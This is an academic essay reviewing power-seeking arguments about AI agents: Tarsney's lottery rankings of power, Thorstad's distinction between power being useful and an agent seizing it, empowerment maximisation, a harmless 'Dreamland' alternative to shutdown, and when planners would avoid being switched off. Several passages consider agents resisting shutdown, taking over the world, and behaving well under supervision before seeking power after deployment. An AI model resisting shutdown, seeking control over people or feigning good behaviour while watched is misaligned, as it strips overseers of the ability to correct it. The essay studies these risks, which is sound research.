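Learning can increase an agent's practical power, because an agent that understands its actions better can make better use of them. In the lottery example, learning raised the agent's score from 1/2 to 3/4. This power comes from knowledge, and the agent doesn't necessarily take anything from anyone else to gain it.

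Hayashi and Takahashi also describe an agent choosing between two regions that offer the same short-term reward but different amounts of control. They are right that an agent with a drive for empowerment would choose the region with more control, which shows that power-seeking doesn't have to be a means to some other goal. But the paper doesn't establish that every ideal reward-maximising agent has this drive.

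### Which situation gives an agent more power?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks what we can predict about an agent if we know nothing about its goals except that it has some. He describes each situation by the set of lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes, that the agent can choose from. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the agent's choices in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

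Survival usually increases an agent's choices in this way, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get roughly the same outcome as if it had been destroyed. Free information can't reduce its choices, since the agent can ignore what it learns. Money and energy may give it more choices of every kind. These results support the survival claim for many goals.

Most real decisions involve giving up some options to gain others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can correctly predict which situation an agent with an unknown goal is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, Veto, the agent rules out one outcome and the other three become equally likely. In another, Boost, the agent picks one outcome to have a probability of 1/2, and the other three have 1/6 each.

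| Measure | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Value to an agent that wants to avoid one outcome | 1 | 0.83 |
| Value to an agent that wants only one outcome | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Empowerment, in bits | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Heitzig and Potham's measure with ζ = 2, in bits | −1.17 | 0 |

The first two rows show why the ranking fails. An agent that is happy with almost anything prefers Veto, and one that is hard to please prefers Boost. If we don't know which kind is more common, we can't say which situation a random agent will probably choose.

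An agent that maximises empowerment, however, would choose Veto, which has the higher empowerment score. The measure that Heitzig and Potham propose favours Boost, if each of the four outcomes counts as one goal. So a robot that used their measure to increase a person's power would put that person in Boost, while a robot that used empowerment would choose Veto.

Tarsney qualifies his own negative result by considering absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises its expected utility can do better than this, whatever its goal. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. In the example with four outcomes, absolute power also gives the highest possible empowerment, 2 bits. The ranking problem therefore matters less if an agent has a good chance of gaining overwhelming power, and more in a world of many competing agents, where even the most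 powerful can't control everything and trying to gain power is risky.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that people often combine in arguments that AI systems will be dangerous: that power would be useful to an agent, that the agent would pursue power, and that it would pursue enough to permanently disempower humanity. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A theorem about the usefulness of power therefore doesn't show what an agent will do to get it.

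He adds that showing that agents resist shutdown doesn't establish the takeover claim, because an agent could resist shutdown without wanting to control anyone. Drawing on Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, he also notes that disempowering humanity might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. But Gallow also finds that agents with random desires tend to preserve those desires and leave less to chance. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad objects that many such arguments assume agents are clever enough to overpower humanity but unable to understand or respond to the reasons against doing so.

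Thorstad's point about the bank robbery is less reassuring about an agent whose only objective is empowerment, because that agent has no concern for people or the law to weigh against gaining more control. It might even know that people would oppose what it does. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) answers a similar objection by arguing that an AI may know what people want and still not do it, unless its objective gives it a reason to.

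An empowerment-maximizing agent is limited by its horizon, its model of the world, its available actions and its sensors. Controlling a distant city would increase its empowerment only if its sensors could detect the difference within its horizon, or if people there could restrict it during that time if it didn't control them. An agent that looks a few seconds ahead and senses only its own position has little to gain from a takeover. Under the same formula for empowerment, an agent with rich sensors, an accurate model of society and a horizon of many years might have a great deal to gain.

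Thorstad also argues that designers might avoid the danger. Suppose that, instead of an off state, they give an agent access to "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states that it can move between freely but never leave. The counting theorem suggests that most goals would favour going there. If we find this absurd because the states of Dreamland are so similar, we should also doubt the counting argument about shutdown.

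An empowerment-driven agent, however, might go to Dreamland. On open floor, the two-step agent can reach 13 cells, so a Dreamland with 14 states that its sensor can tell apart would score higher. With a horizon of 11 steps it could reach 265 cells, so Dreamland would need at least 266 such states. A simple counter could provide far more. Dreamland might keep the agent harmlessly occupied, but the agent still wouldn't be willing to be shut down, because an off state would score lower than Dreamland.

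Agents don't always have to compete for control. In an example from Tarsney, friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever toppings any of the others suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. When agents maximize empowerment, it also arises if one agent's actions disturb another's sensors or block its movements, as with the linked pendulums.

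*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a related point about the survival claim. To show that shutdown will be catastrophically difficult, one must show not only that agents usually avoid being switched off, but that they would do so in the particular situations where their actions would lead to catastrophe if they were left on, given all their goals together. A pure empowerment maximiser has only one goal, so the condition about combined goals is easier to assess. But destroying much of the world could reduce its options, so each situation still has to be considered separately.

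Other researchers think the step to catastrophe is likely. Turner predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could reinforce goals that reward power-seeking, because an agent with such goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise misbehaviour. After deployment, it might seek power more openly. Both arguments rely on assumptions about the agent's capabilities and training. Tarsney, who doesn't defend the whole argument for catastrophe, notes that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be enough to worry about.

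### Following a gradient or making a plan

All of these arguments assume that an agent chooses between possible futures, or at least that training has taught it to act as if it did. The learning rules for homeokinesis and predictive information instead use the latest readings at each step to estimate which small change to the controller would improve the objective's current value, and then make that change. A robot using these rules could roll towards an off switch without ever comparing staying on with being turned off. Stumpy didn't struggle when someone held it, although being held left it with almost no predictive information.

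These rules fit the influence claim only in a weak sense. They make the robot's movements respond more strongly to its sensors, and those movements affect its next readings, but the rules don't make it seek situations where it would have more influence. They also give it no reason to protect itself or restrain others, though it may do either by accident.

Turner and Tadepalli's result covers many agents that are far from optimal, so these rules aren't excluded just because they are simple. The result would apply to a homeokinetic robot if someone could direct it to different outcomes by changing its settings, much as changing a reward function redirects a planner. Changing the robot's learning rate or sensors alters its movements, but the experiments don't show that such changes could steer it to any outcome someone chose.

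A planner with the same objective as the local predictive information rule could behave very differently, even when it controls just one neuron. The rule keeps the neuron switching back and forth. It lowers the bias until the neuron jumps to its other state, where the TiPI is lower. A planner that could foresee this drop would stop just before the jump and leave the neuron almost still.

Whether a planner that minimizes the time-loop error would avoid shutdown depends on its forward model. With one sensor, the error is E = ξ²/L², where ξ is the prediction error and L is the sensitivity of the loop. Suppose the sensor's reading freezes when the robot is off. If the model predicts each reading from the last one, the prediction is perfect and L is 1, so E is zero and the planner would have a reason to switch the robot off. If the model predicts readings only from the robot's actions, L is zero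 and even slight sensor noise makes E infinite, so the planner would have a very strong reason to avoid shutdown.

A planner that maximised predictive information over an unlimited recording would avoid an off state with constant readings, but it wouldn't necessarily seek control. It could get 5.9 bits without acting, by watching a display that cycles through 60 different symbols. Adding a second display that cycles through seven symbols would raise this to 8.7 bits, so the planner would have reasons to collect displays, protect its power supply and stop people from turning anything off. If it maximised TiPI instead, the displays would add nothing, because it could predict all the later symbols exactly from those at the start of the window.

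A planner that minimised the time-loop error could also have a reason to avoid people or restrict their movements before they jostled the robot. If a jostle doubled the robot's prediction error, E would become four times as large, provided the sensitivity stayed the same. The local rule responds only after the robot has been jostled, by changing the controller more quickly.
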